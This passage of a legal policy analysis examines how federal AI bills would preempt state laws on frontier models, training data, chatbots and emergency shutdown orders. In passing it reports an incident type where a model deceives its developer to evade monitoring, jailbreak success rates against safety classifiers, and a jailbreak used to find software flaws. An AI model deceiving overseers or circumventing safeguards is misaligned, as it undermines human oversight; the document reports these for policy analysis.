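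The sponsors' own list is different again. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan names two California laws that the draft would preempt: AB 2013, on training data, and part of SB 942, on marking AI-generated content. It lists the three frontier laws separately, as laws the draft would "federalize". Roll Call noted that the bill doesn't make this distinction. Subsection (b) would stop states from enforcing either group of laws, but what replaces them would differ. Federal duties modeled on the frontier laws would replace those laws, and state attorneys general could help enforce the new duties. Most developers covered by AB 2013 would have no equivalent federal duty, and voluntary federal standards would replace SB 942's mandatory marking.

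The table applies both tests to each law. "Blocked" means that the state could not enforce the law while section 121 was in force.

| Law | Main duty, and who bears it | Act of development it touches | Facial test | Functional test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers publish reports; large ones also write and follow a risk framework | Evaluating models and deciding on release | Mostly blocked | Mostly blocked |
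| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, plus a filing before a large developer develops a model | The same, and training | Mostly blocked | Mostly blocked |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as New York's, plus a yearly outside audit | The same, and training | Mostly blocked | Mostly blocked |
| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI systems describe their training data | Training | Probably blocked | Disputed |
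| California SB 942 | Large AI companies mark AI-generated images, audio and video | None, unless the mark is built into the weights | Survives | Mostly survives |
| Texas TRAIGA | Nobody may develop AI systems for certain harmful purposes | Setting objectives and training | Probably survives | Blocked for people who train a model |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Duties on developers of automated decision tools, and rules for the tools' use | Training, if the developer trains a model | Mostly survives | Blocked for some developers |
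| California privacy rule, section 7153 | Duties on businesses that use personal information to train decision tools | Training | Probably blocked | Probably blocked |
| Idaho Conversational AI Safety Act | Chatbot operators make disclosures and protect users at risk | None directly | Survives | Probably survives |

### The frontier laws, part by part

SB 53's central duty, in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires each large frontier developer to publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests models against them, and reviews the results when deciding whether to deploy a model. These steps are almost exactly the "evaluating and deciding" in the definition. The developer must also "comply with" its framework, so the state could penalize it for releasing a model in breach of its own rules. That regulates the release decision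 under either test, though California could argue that it only requires a description and lets the developer choose the thresholds.

Other parts of SB 53 have a better chance of surviving. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new model, so it can publish at the moment of release, which the post-deployment clause covers. The basic report includes items such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions, none of which reveals how the developer built the model. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments, which brings the requirement closer to regulating evaluation. SB 53 also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California could again rely on the post-deployment clause when the statement concerns a released model. A court that considered each duty separately might therefore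 leave some of them in force, although the sponsors expect federal law to take over the whole subject.

New York's version is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Its framework and reporting duties closely follow California's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) adds that no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The statement identifies the company, its addresses, its contacts and, if privately held, anyone who owns at least 5% of it. A company that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day.

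The word "develop" makes this filing a condition of training a model, which section 121 would block however it is interpreted. But New York could keep requiring the statement from companies that *deploy* frontier models there. The act's severability clause preserves the rest of a provision if a court strikes part of it, so the filing requirement could survive without the word "develop."

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its similar filing requirement starts in 2027. The framework duty and a yearly outside audit begin on January 1, 2028, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency rules. Illinois could defend the audit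 separately because an auditor only reviews the developer's decisions, but that would achieve little if section 121 had already displaced most of the rules the audit covers.

Federalizing these laws would change their content. New York and Illinois require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while GAAIA allows 15 days, as California does. GAAIA also drops the New York and Illinois filing programs. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft omits a type of incident all three states include, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. However, the draft does not require actual harm for an incident to be reportable.

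New York and Illinois have procedures for accepting a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if it is substantially equivalent or stricter. A rule with a 15-day deadline would probably not meet that condition. GAAIA would override the state rules whether or not the states considered the federal rule good enough.

The federal audits might still be better than the Illinois ones. Bullock expects auditors in Illinois to compete for clients by being undemanding, since the companies they audit pay them and the act gives no agency express power to write detailed rules. Illinois prohibits financial ties between auditors and the companies they audit and bars payment that depends on the result, but a company could still choose the auditor it expected to be least demanding. GAAIA's federal AI center could license auditors, set minimum requirements for their work and revoke their licenses.

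### Training data and content marks

According to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, AB 2013 requires anyone who develops a generative AI system or service to post documentation about its training data before making it, or a substantial modification of it, publicly available to Californians. The requirement covers systems released since the start of 2022, with the first documents due by January 1, 2026.

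For this law, the facial test is arguably worse for the state than the functional one. The text names training data, which is enough for a judge who looks only at the law's subject to find it preempted. The functional test considers the law's effect, and a company can comply by posting an accurate summary of whatever data it chooses to train on. A supporter of preemption would answer that the company may avoid data it would rather not disclose. Bullock, the sponsors and Chilson all expect at least part of AB 2013 to be preempted, and this result is likely because they agree on it despite their other disagreements.

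California has a stronger case for enforcing its law against older systems. If a company released a chatbot in 2023, its documentation was due long after deployment, and the post-deployment clause arguably protects the duty to keep that documentation posted. For a chatbot released in 2027, the documentation would be due before release. GAAIA could therefore let California enforce the law against old products but not new ones, which is an odd result for a law meant to inform people about the products they use now.

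The sponsors' entry for SB 942 is harder to reconcile with the definition. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the law requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to "watermark" the images, audio and video that their products generate. A company can do this while people are using the product, with ordinary software that marks each finished image and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

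Trahan's office does not identify the part of SB 942 that it considers preempted. It may mean any duty that a developer could meet only by training the model to mark its own output. That might matter for published weights, because someone who runs the model at home can delete the marking software. But if the sponsors think that section 121 displaces an ordinary duty to mark content, they read "development" more broadly than their text defines it. The entry gives some support to Bullock's complaint that the draft's reach is hard to predict, though SB 942 is not among his examples.

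### Laws that apply to both models and systems

Texas, Colorado and the California privacy regulator wrote rules for AI systems or decision tools, and some of the people those rules cover also train models. Whether section 121 protects a company depends on what that company did.

TRAIGA's ban on developing a system intended to produce illegal deepfakes would apply both to someone who fine-tunes an image model on photographs of a real person and to someone who rents access to an existing model and writes instructions for it. Only the first person has set a training objective and changed weights. Under the functional test, section 121 could therefore block Texas from applying the ban to the first person's work but not to the second's, giving more protection to the person who did more to build the tool.

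The practical damage would be limited. Trahan's office lists laws against child sexual abuse material among the general laws that GAAIA preserves, and Texas could still punish someone for making or sharing illegal images. The facial test would avoid the anomaly because TRAIGA's prohibition refers to systems. An exception for *training a model with the intent to commit a crime* would also avoid it.

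Colorado enacted SB 26-189 to replace an earlier, more demanding law on algorithmic bias. According to *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, the new law covers technology that processes personal data and produces outputs used to make, guide or assist decisions about individuals. Colorado's definition of "developer" includes makers of whole decision tools and of components intended for them.

Bullock says GAAIA would "almost certainly" preempt Colorado's SB 26-189. Chilson replies that this is almost certainly wrong for the law as a whole, since only some of the developers it covers train models. Chilson has the better argument, because GAAIA's definition of a developer excludes employers and firms that build on a rented model. But the definition does cover a vendor that trains its own model on past hiring decisions, so GAAIA could preempt a Colorado duty that governed how the vendor trained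 it.

Bullock and Chilson come closer to agreement on California's section 7153, part of the regulations under the state's consumer privacy act. It addresses businesses that process personal information to train automated decision tools, so its subject is training. Yet Trahan's office says GAAIA would preserve consumer privacy laws as laws of general applicability.

Both statements can be true if a court examines the rule separately from the act. McGuireWoods, a law firm that advises businesses on the draft, describes subsection (b) as covering any "law or regulation" that specifically regulates model development. The privacy act applies to many uses of personal information, but section 7153 covers only one of them. California's strongest case would be for any part of the rule that applies when a business supplies a finished tool to a customer, since the state could treat that as an activity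 after deployment.

### The argument that only retraining works

Idaho's law governs chatbot operators, meaning those who make the service available to the public. Their duties include making disclosures, having protocols for suicidal users, protecting minors, and providing account and privacy tools. A model's developer is not liable when a third-party operator violates the law. Although the law does not appear to regulate training, Bullock lists it among those that GAAIA might preempt, because he thinks training or fine-tuning is the only realistic way for operators to comply with some chatbot safety laws.

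ARI makes a broader version of that argument. It contends that protections in several fields inevitably reach the development stage:

- **Bias.** Nobody can patch discrimination in the application, and the records that would prove it are in the developer's hands.
- **Labor.** An employer cannot fix a model that suppresses wages or dismisses workers unfairly without changing how someone trained it. A state could ban such tools from workplaces, but ARI considers that blunt and unlikely.
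- **Child safety.** If a law requires that a chatbot not be capable of encouraging self-harm, "the only way to comply is to train the model differently".
- **Likeness.** To stop a model from copying an artist, a developer must train it not to or remove the artist's work from the data.

ARI's concern about evidence is justified. A rejected job applicant may be able to show that a tool favors men, but proving why could require training records. Section 121 could stop a state from ordering every developer to keep those records. The applicant could still sue under the common law, but could not obtain the records if the developer had never kept them.

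Many companies can comply without retraining a model. An employer can stop using a wage tool, limit how far the tool may lower an offer, or have a manager decide. A music service can refuse requests that name a singer and compare its output with protected voices before releasing it. These measures may cost more or work less well than a better model, and they have no effect once someone is running published weights at home.

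Chilson's list of tools for chatbots includes system prompts, age-aware settings, crisis protocols, filters and human review. Many chatbot companies train no models of their own, so they could not obey a law that only retraining could satisfy. That is a reason to think legislators did not intend such a law, although it doesn't prove that the available tools are good enough.

### Keeping a chatbot from encouraging self-harm

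State laws can frame this duty as a required procedure or a required result. New York requires operators of AI companions to have a protocol for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation or self-harm, and the system must refer such users to crisis services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026). An operator can comply with a filter and a helpline message. To comply with a law that no chatbot may ever encourage self-harm, an operator would need every available layer of protection.

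| Layer | What it can do | Main weakness | Development under section 121? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Make harmful replies less likely, however the user phrases the conversation | Cannot guarantee a safe reply | Yes, before the new weights are deployed |
| System prompt | Tell the model to respond with concern and suggest help | The model may stop following it | No, for a deployed model |
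| Filter | Block a dangerous reply or display a helpline | Misses indirect language and raises false alarms | No, though training the filter is |
| Age check | Give minors stricter settings | Misjudges some ages and does not help adults | No |
| Human review | Interpret an ambiguous conversation | Slow, costly and intrusive | No |

Some of the best evidence that filters can work comes from research on a different danger. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues at Anthropic added filters to a Claude model's inputs and outputs to stop users from extracting help with weapons. In automated tests, the success rate of attempts to get around the model's safeguards fell from 86% to 4.4%. The filters increased refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points, but they increased the computation needed to run the model by about 24%. They did not change the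 model's weights, so an operator could have made the same improvement to a model it did not train.

Self-harm is probably harder to filter than a request for instructions to make a nerve agent, which usually looks dangerous by itself. The meaning of a message like "I won't be a burden after Friday" depends on what the user said before it. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT had failed to block some content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier rated the content as less serious than it was.

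In the same post, OpenAI said that training had a related weakness, because parts of a model's safety training could degrade over a long conversation. ChatGPT might suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer its safeguards were supposed to prevent. Further training helped. That October, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. These conversations were chosen to be difficult, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower, but neither layer came close to guaranteeing that the model would behave as intended.

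The two layers also fail in different ways. Suppose a service has a million conversations a day, of which 1,000 involve a user at risk. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will catch 950, miss 50, and flag 9,990 other conversations, so only about 9% of its alarms are real. If the service responds to an alarm by showing a helpline number, false alarms do little harm and the operator can make the filter more sensitive. If it ends the conversation or calls the police, false alarms matter a great deal. Fine-tuning can help with the 50 conversations the filter missed because it changes how the model answers even when the filter raises no alarm.

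Chilson is right that operators can comply with a law like Idaho's or New York's without changing weights. ARI is right about a law that requires a model to be *incapable* of encouraging self-harm, though retraining would not reliably achieve that either. ARI's case is strongest for models whose weights are published. A person who downloads such a model can run it without an operator, so the developer's training is the main protection, and the person can undo some of it by fine-tuning.

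A court using Bullock's functional test would have to decide whether companies could "realistically" obey a chatbot law without retraining. The answer depends partly on the standard the legislature sets. If the law requires reasonable measures to detect and interrupt encouragement of self-harm, an operator with a good filter and a crisis protocol can comply. If the law makes every harmful reply a violation, operators with weak models may have to replace them, and a developer has a better argument that the law regulates training.

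### Laws that states have not passed yet

Bullock considers losing existing laws less important than losing the ones states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. He writes that the three frontier laws were meant to be a foundation for later ones. As models become more capable and their risks harder to deny, he expects states to adopt measures that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026.

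The choice between the facial and functional tests would matter little for many of these measures. An order to pause training after a warning sign, for example, names an act in the definition, so section 121 would block it under either test.

The three-year ban would also set back future state laws more than existing ones. Preemption makes a state statute unenforceable but does not repeal it, so SB 53 could become enforceable again when section 121 expired. But subsection (b) bars states from *establishing* laws on development as well as enforcing them, which could stop a legislature from passing a new one in 2029, even if it took effect only after the ban ended. Illinois allowed about eighteen months between the governor's signature and the start of its audit duty. If a ban expired in early 2030 and a state passed a similar law six months later, its first audits would not begin until about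 2032.

On June 16, more than 200 state legislators asked Congress to remove preemption from the draft, warning that it would hamper them while AI was advancing quickly. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counted 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent. The near-even split suggests that the objection is more about state government's powers than either party's view of AI.

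In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), sponsors Obernolte and Trahan argue for a single rule because companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all fifty. They say that protection should not depend on a person's zip code and that developers should not have to navigate dozens of legal regimes. In the announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Houchin adds that a patchwork of fifty state laws would cause the country to fall behind China.

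This argument is strongest for training. A chatbot company can display a different warning in Idaho, but a laboratory is unlikely to train a separate frontier model for each state. If California prohibited a kind of training data and Texas required it, no single model could satisfy both. Even without a direct conflict, the strictest state's law could determine how a laboratory trains the model it releases nationwide, affecting people who cannot vote in that state.

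The existing frontier laws are a weaker example of the problem because they largely share definitions and framework duties. A company can write one framework for all three states and meet New York's 72-hour deadline everywhere. The sponsors' concern is more persuasive for the future laws Bullock hopes to see, which would go further and might well differ more from state to state.

The argument about zip codes is awkward when applied to children, because GAAIA has no child safety rules of its own and a child's protection would still depend on which state the child lives in. According to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, a spokesperson for Obernolte said the congressman intends Congress to enact child protections in separate legislation. If section 121 became law first and a court read it functionally, states could lose the ability to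 enforce some chatbot rules before any federal replacement existed.

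## Other ways to write the boundary in a federal bill

Section 121 of GAAIA shields certain acts from state law until deployment. Congress could instead define who counts as a developer, or list the subjects that states may not regulate. It could also leave "development" undefined, as parts of the FRONTIER Act do, and let regulators and judges work out what the word covers.

### Defining the developer

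The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* is a private draft by Dean W. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. A company is a developer under Ball's definition only if it sets the objectives and also performs or directs the "training, fine-tuning, or release of a model". Release includes deciding whether, when and how to make the model or its weights available.

GAAIA's definition of a developer, unlike Ball's, does not mention release. This difference would matter to a hospital chain that orders a custom model to summarize discharge notes. Under GAAIA, the chain might not be a developer, because a contractor runs the training. Under Ball's wording, the chain would be a developer if it set the objective and decided when doctors could start using the model. It would still have to show that "never omit a medication" counts as an objective under that wording.

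Much of GAAIA's wording matches Ball's. Both texts use the same phrase about training objectives, and both treat anyone who fine-tunes an existing model as the developer of the result. The FRONTIER Act shares other phrases with his draft, including "Covered Subject Area" and "new substantive obligations". House staff may have copied Ball, who wrote first, but advocates often send the same language to several offices, and all the drafters may have worked from an earlier text.

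A role-based definition settles which companies a law concerns, but one company can do many things. OpenAI, for example, both trains models and runs ChatGPT. If a federal law simply barred states from regulating developers, states could not require OpenAI to have a suicide protocol for ChatGPT, but they could require one from a rival that rents a model instead of training its own. Ball avoids this with two further limits. His three-year ban on state laws covers only algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and mental health. It also applies only "to the extent such obligations regulate model development, training, evaluation, or release". The words "to the extent" would let a court block part of a statute and keep the rest, whereas GAAIA's post-deployment clause is unclear on whether a court could do so. But Ball never defines "development", so his draft still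 needs a boundary between acts as well as a definition of the people who perform them.

The AI LEAD Act, the U.S. Senate bill on product liability, defines a developer more broadly, as a person who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system. Its definition of "design" covers much of what GAAIA calls development, including choosing training data, training, testing and fine-tuning. It also covers auditing and any "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the product, so a developer that failed to take reasonable care could be liable for an ability it did not mean to create.

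These broad definitions limit the states very little, because Section 304 displaces only state laws that conflict with the act and lets states adopt stronger protections. Adding an activity to the AI LEAD Act's "design" gives an injured person another ground for suing, whereas adding one to GAAIA's "development" takes power from the states.

Representative Michael Baumgartner's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (H.R. 5388, 2025) defines AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems, but not "developer" or "development". For five years, it would bar states from enforcing most laws that regulate any of these three kinds of product once they have "entered into interstate commerce". The bill would therefore block most rules on how companies use AI as well as rules on how they build it. A state could argue that a model still in training has not entered commerce.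 If a court agreed, states would keep their power over unreleased models and lose it over products, the reverse of GAAIA's arrangement.

H.R. 5388 also exempts any provision "to the extent that the violation of such provision carries a criminal penalty". A state could therefore preserve a chatbot rule by making violations a misdemeanor, which is an odd incentive in a bill meant to lighten the burden of state regulation.

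### Listing subjects that states may not regulate

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, which is in committee in the U.S. House of Representatives, bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three subject areas:

| Subject | A state duty it would block | A state duty outside the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Risk transparency | Publish how the company tests models for help with biological weapons | Publish a list of the copyrighted books in the training data |
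| Outside auditing | Hire an auditor to review safeguards against catastrophic risk | Hire an auditor to check a hiring model for bias |
| Incident reporting | Report the theft of a model's weights to the state | Tell customers that a thief has copied their conversations |

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary by the reviewer who went through GAAIA section by section, contrasts this list with GAAIA's "blanket development-side rule". The list is shorter but has no expiration date, and Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that it would permanently constrain the states. The commentary adds that nothing in the bill links the preemption to the federal duties, so the ban on state rules could remain in force if a court struck down the federal transparency rules.

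The limits of the incident-reporting area are uncertain. It includes "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", such as the material failure of a safety mitigation, and those words do not require a catastrophe. If a state required chatbot developers to report any case where a crisis filter failed and an adult user died, a company could argue that this is a safety incident involving a model. The state could point to the next item, which covers "other events" that bear on catastrophic harm. The word "other" implies that the incidents in the first item bear on catastrophic harm too.

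The word "new" is also ambiguous, and deleting it would remove the ambiguity. It could mean duties beyond those that general law already imposes, or duties that a state creates after the bill becomes law. A court would more likely choose the first reading, because under the second, California, New York and Illinois could keep enforcing their existing frontier laws. The sponsors' summary names those three laws as ones the bill would displace, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, and section 9 covers enforcing a law as well as adopting one.

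On its face, Section 9 would let a state ban the release of a model outright, even though it would block the state from requiring a certificate before release. For example, a state law that forbids anyone to release a model scoring above 60% on a test of weapons knowledge is not covered by the list, because it requires no disclosure, outside audit or incident report. GAAIA would very probably preempt the same law. In the sponsors' announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters contrasts the bill's uniform standards with a fifty-state patchwork, and differing state bans on release would be an extreme form of patchwork.

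A company could still challenge the prohibition by arguing that it obstructs the purposes of the FRONTIER Act, which generally leaves release decisions to developers. Federal law displaces state laws that obstruct its purposes, even without an express clause. That argument is less certain than one based on the text, so a sponsor who wants to block such laws should add *limits on releasing a model because of catastrophic risk* to the list.

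### How the old boundary returns

Section 9 has four exceptions. States may enforce generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, protect minors from harms arising from the use of AI systems, and govern their own purchases and use of AI. They may also regulate "the use or deployment of AI systems by deployers or users", as long as they impose no substantive obligations on developers "with respect to model development, training, evaluation, or release".

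The bill does not define any of the four activities in that condition, which is nearly identical to the one in Ball's draft. GAAIA's definition at least ends at deployment. Suppose a state requires electric utilities that use AI to balance their grids to report every incident in which the AI nearly caused a major blackout, and to include the results of their monthly accuracy checks. The reporting rule may fall within a covered subject, so the state needs the exception for deployment. Under GAAIA, the monthly checks would be activities after deployment. Under the FRONTIER Act, they might be "evaluation", and the state could lose that part of its rule if the utility counts as a developer.

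The utility might well count as a developer. Section 9(d) defines an "artificial intelligence developer" as an entity that "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" a model for its own use or for others. A utility that bought its model outright owns it, even though it trained nothing. The definition excludes an entity that is "solely a deployer", but the bill does not define "deployer", and this utility fits both descriptions. If it rented the same model from a vendor, it would have a much stronger claim to be solely a deployer. The state's power over grid safety would then depend on whether the utility bought or rented the model.

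"Release" causes a similar problem. The bill defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party, which is also what most people mean by releasing one. A state rule that applies on launch day could therefore concern both deployment, which states may regulate, and release, where they may not impose duties on developers. A court could try to separate release and deployment by treating release as something a developer does with a model and deployment as something a deployer does with a system. GAAIA handles this better because its post-deployment clause preserves laws on activities "upon" deployment.

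That distinction requires a definition of "model". Section 2(3) of the FRONTIER Act gives "AI", "artificial intelligence" and "artificial intelligence model" the meanings they have in section 5002 of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, but section 5002 does not define "artificial intelligence model". It defines "artificial intelligence" as a kind of machine-based system. H.R. 5388 cites the same section only for "artificial intelligence" and supplies its own definition of a model.

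A judge could give "model" its ordinary technical meaning or decide that Congress meant all three terms to share the one definition that exists. Under the second reading, a model would be a system, so a chatbot's instructions and filters would be part of it. Copying GAAIA's definition of a model as a set of weights would fix the cross-reference in one sentence.

### Using "development" without a definition

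Two parts of the FRONTIER Act regulate development directly. Section 4(k) forbids a large frontier developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

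The filing rule is easy to satisfy, since a company can file before it starts any work that might count. The likelier danger is an accidental lapse. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it and renew its statement by the date of any material change. If an investor crosses 5% and nobody updates the form for thirty days, the company could owe $300,000, at $10,000 a day. Whether it was "developing" during those thirty days depends on an undefined word, but a company that large could pay the penalty easily. (Section 4 also has a general penalty of up to $1 million a day. Courts usually apply the more specific penalty when two overlap.)

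The penalties for violating an emergency order are far heavier, and they apply only to these orders. A violation can cost up to $10 million, and each day counts as a separate violation, so ignoring an order for 45 days could cost up to $450 million. A person who willfully violates an order, or willfully directs someone else to, faces up to ten years in prison. An order also binds the developer's affiliates and anyone who knows about the order and acts in concert with them, which could include a cloud host that keeps a suspended training run going.

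If an order required a laboratory to suspend "development" of a model without further detail, restarting a training run would plainly violate it. The order would be less clear about whether the laboratory may test the model to see if the danger remains, or collect data for a successor. The bill's other uses of the word do not settle this. Section 2(4) defines "AI-related development expenditures" to include spending on training, security and evaluation, which suggests that development is the whole process. But the same sentence lists "development" beside training and evaluation, as though it were separate.

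GAAIA's definition would be a poor substitute. It includes evaluation, so an order to stop development would halt the tests that might show the model had become safe. It also ends at deployment, so a laboratory could claim that further training of a deployed model was not development. The definition suits a clause that divides power between governments, but an emergency order needs a definition that covers changes to weights at any time and permits safety testing unless the Secretary forbids it.

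### Fair notice and the contents of an order

The Constitution's guarantee of due process bars the government from punishing people under a rule too vague for them to know what it forbids. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside indecency findings against two broadcasters, including fines of about $1.24 million, because the agency had changed its policy after the broadcasts. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court said it tolerates more vagueness in rules for businesses, which can ask officials what a rule means, and less in criminal laws. It added that requiring proof of intent can make a vague rule fairer. The word "willfully" should therefore keep an engineer who honestly misreads an order out of prison, but the civil penalty does not require proof of intent.

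Section 8 reduces the problem by making the Secretary spell things out. Every order must:

- name the developer and the models it covers
- describe, "with reasonable particularity", the acts or circumstances that create the risk
- describe the suspensions or restrictions
- give a timeline for compliance
- state the criteria for lifting the order
- describe any corrective action that could remove the risk.

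The Secretary can also limit an order to certain users, purposes or channels, or to a model that lacks specified safeguards. An order could forbid further reinforcement learning on one named model while allowing evaluations to continue on isolated computers. A company that received such a specific order would hardly need a statutory definition of development.

The bill requires "reasonable particularity" only in describing what causes the risk. The requirement to describe the restrictions has no such standard, so an order could describe the danger in detail and then suspend all development. Applying the same standard to both descriptions would fix this and create almost no work for the government.

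A developer may be able to get a vague order clarified. The Secretary must normally give notice and an opportunity to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, but may skip this step if the risk is too urgent. After receiving the order, the developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. If the developer requests a hearing on day 10, the decision might not come until day 40. The provisional order lapses by day 45, so the Secretary would have only five days to issue a final order. A final order lasts up to 90 days and can be renewed on a new finding.

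During the provisional period, courts can hear constitutional claims about section 8 or the Secretary's authority, but they cannot otherwise review the order. That makes clear drafting more important, because a company that disagrees with the Secretary about the meaning of "development" may have to stop work for weeks before a judge can consider the question.

### The Fable 5 order and the exclusive federal power

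Section 8(l) makes this process the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, may restrict a frontier developer's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A restriction imposed another way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. The export-control order on Claude Fable 5 shows why such a clause is appealing and how officials could get around it.

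Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, three days after it launched the model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred any foreign national from accessing Fable 5 and the related model Mythos 5, and included no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. It understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the jailbreak was used to find a few minor software flaws that were already known, and Anthropic said that other public models could find them too.

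The Commerce Department relied on laws written for other purposes. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds, which are a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule on diversion to foreign military intelligence. The department had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that this matters because a customer gets answers to questions but never receives the weights or source code, so it is a stretch to say that Anthropic has released the technology. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23.

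The department exempted some trusted users of Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, before any court had to rule on the matter. Fable 5 returned the next day. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, complains that the parties settled through private letters. The government published no standard explaining what had triggered the order or satisfied its concerns.

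If the FRONTIER Act had been in force, Anthropic would have argued that the government was really worried about cyberattacks and had to use section 8. The department could have answered that its stated grounds were military intelligence and national security, and that it had never alleged an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who feared a $600 million attack that injured nobody also could not use section 8, because the damage would fall short of the bill's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic risk. Section 8(l) would not stop that official from trying export controls again.

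The clause therefore restrains the government most when the danger is greatest. An agency with strong evidence of a coming catastrophe must make findings and hold a hearing, while one with weaker evidence can look for another statute to use. A vague letter also helps the agency, because the developer has to show the ground on which the government acted. Congress could fix this by making section 8 the exclusive means of *withdrawing a deployed frontier model from the public because of its capabilities*. The government could still use ordinary export controls against a company that sent its model's weights to a foreign military.

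Section 8 might not have supported any order on the June facts. The definition of catastrophic risk includes help with a cyber weapon only if the assistance "is not publicly available", so Anthropic could have cited its evidence about other models to argue that Fable's help didn't qualify. The department would have replied that the bill separately excludes information available from a source "other than a foundation model", which implies that Fable should not be exempt because rival AI models offer the same help. Maldonado would require the government to show that open-weight or foreign systems do not already offer the same capability before it restricts an American closed-weight model.

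Section 8 meets most of the demands critics made after the shutdown. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" and notice to congressional committees within 48 hours. The bill requires notice within three days and a written finding for every final order, but it lets the Secretary act on a risk before any harm occurs. If a model could help someone attack a power grid, an order that had to wait for ongoing harm would come too late to prevent the attack.

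### Four state laws under each method

The table applies each method to four state laws. The last column shows the results if Congress enacts GAAIA's ban on laws "specifically regulating" model development but deletes the definition.

| State law | GAAIA's list of acts | Ball's developer, within his four subjects | FRONTIER Act's three subjects | "Development" undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must publish summaries of their training data | Probably blocked | Probably blocked | Survives, unless the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk | Probably blocked |
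| Frontier developers must hire outside auditors to review their risk controls | Mostly blocked | Survives, though a duty to publish the findings may not | Blocked | Disputed |
| Chatbot operators must protect minors who mention self-harm | Probably survives | Survives, unless it dictates how developers train models | Survives | Probably survives |
| A start-up that fine-tunes an open model to rank job applicants must test it for bias before release | Blocked | Blocked | Survives | Disputed |

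California's training-data law shows how much the sponsors' approach changed between June and July. Trahan's office expected GAAIA to displace that law. The FRONTIER Act covers training disclosures only where they relate to catastrophic risk, and a summary meant to show whose work or personal information a company used would rarely relate to that risk.

Ball's draft gives the opposite result from the FRONTIER Act on all four of these laws, at least in part. The draft's subjects include disclosure and discrimination but not auditing, so Illinois could keep its audits. They also include mental health, so the draft would block a child-safety law that specified how developers must train a model. The FRONTIER Act's exception for protecting minors has no condition about development or training, so a state could probably order a developer to train a chatbot's model not to encourage self-harm in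 children. GAAIA would block such an order.

The start-up is a developer under GAAIA, Ball's draft and section 9(d) of the FRONTIER Act, but only the first two would protect it from the bias test, because the FRONTIER Act doesn't cover testing for bias. If Congress left "development" undefined, the start-up would have to persuade a court that adapting someone else's model counts as developing one. GAAIA settles that question in a single sentence about fine-tuning.

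H.R. 5388 would block all four laws during its moratorium, except any that carry criminal penalties. The AI LEAD Act would leave all four in force unless they conflict with its liability rules.
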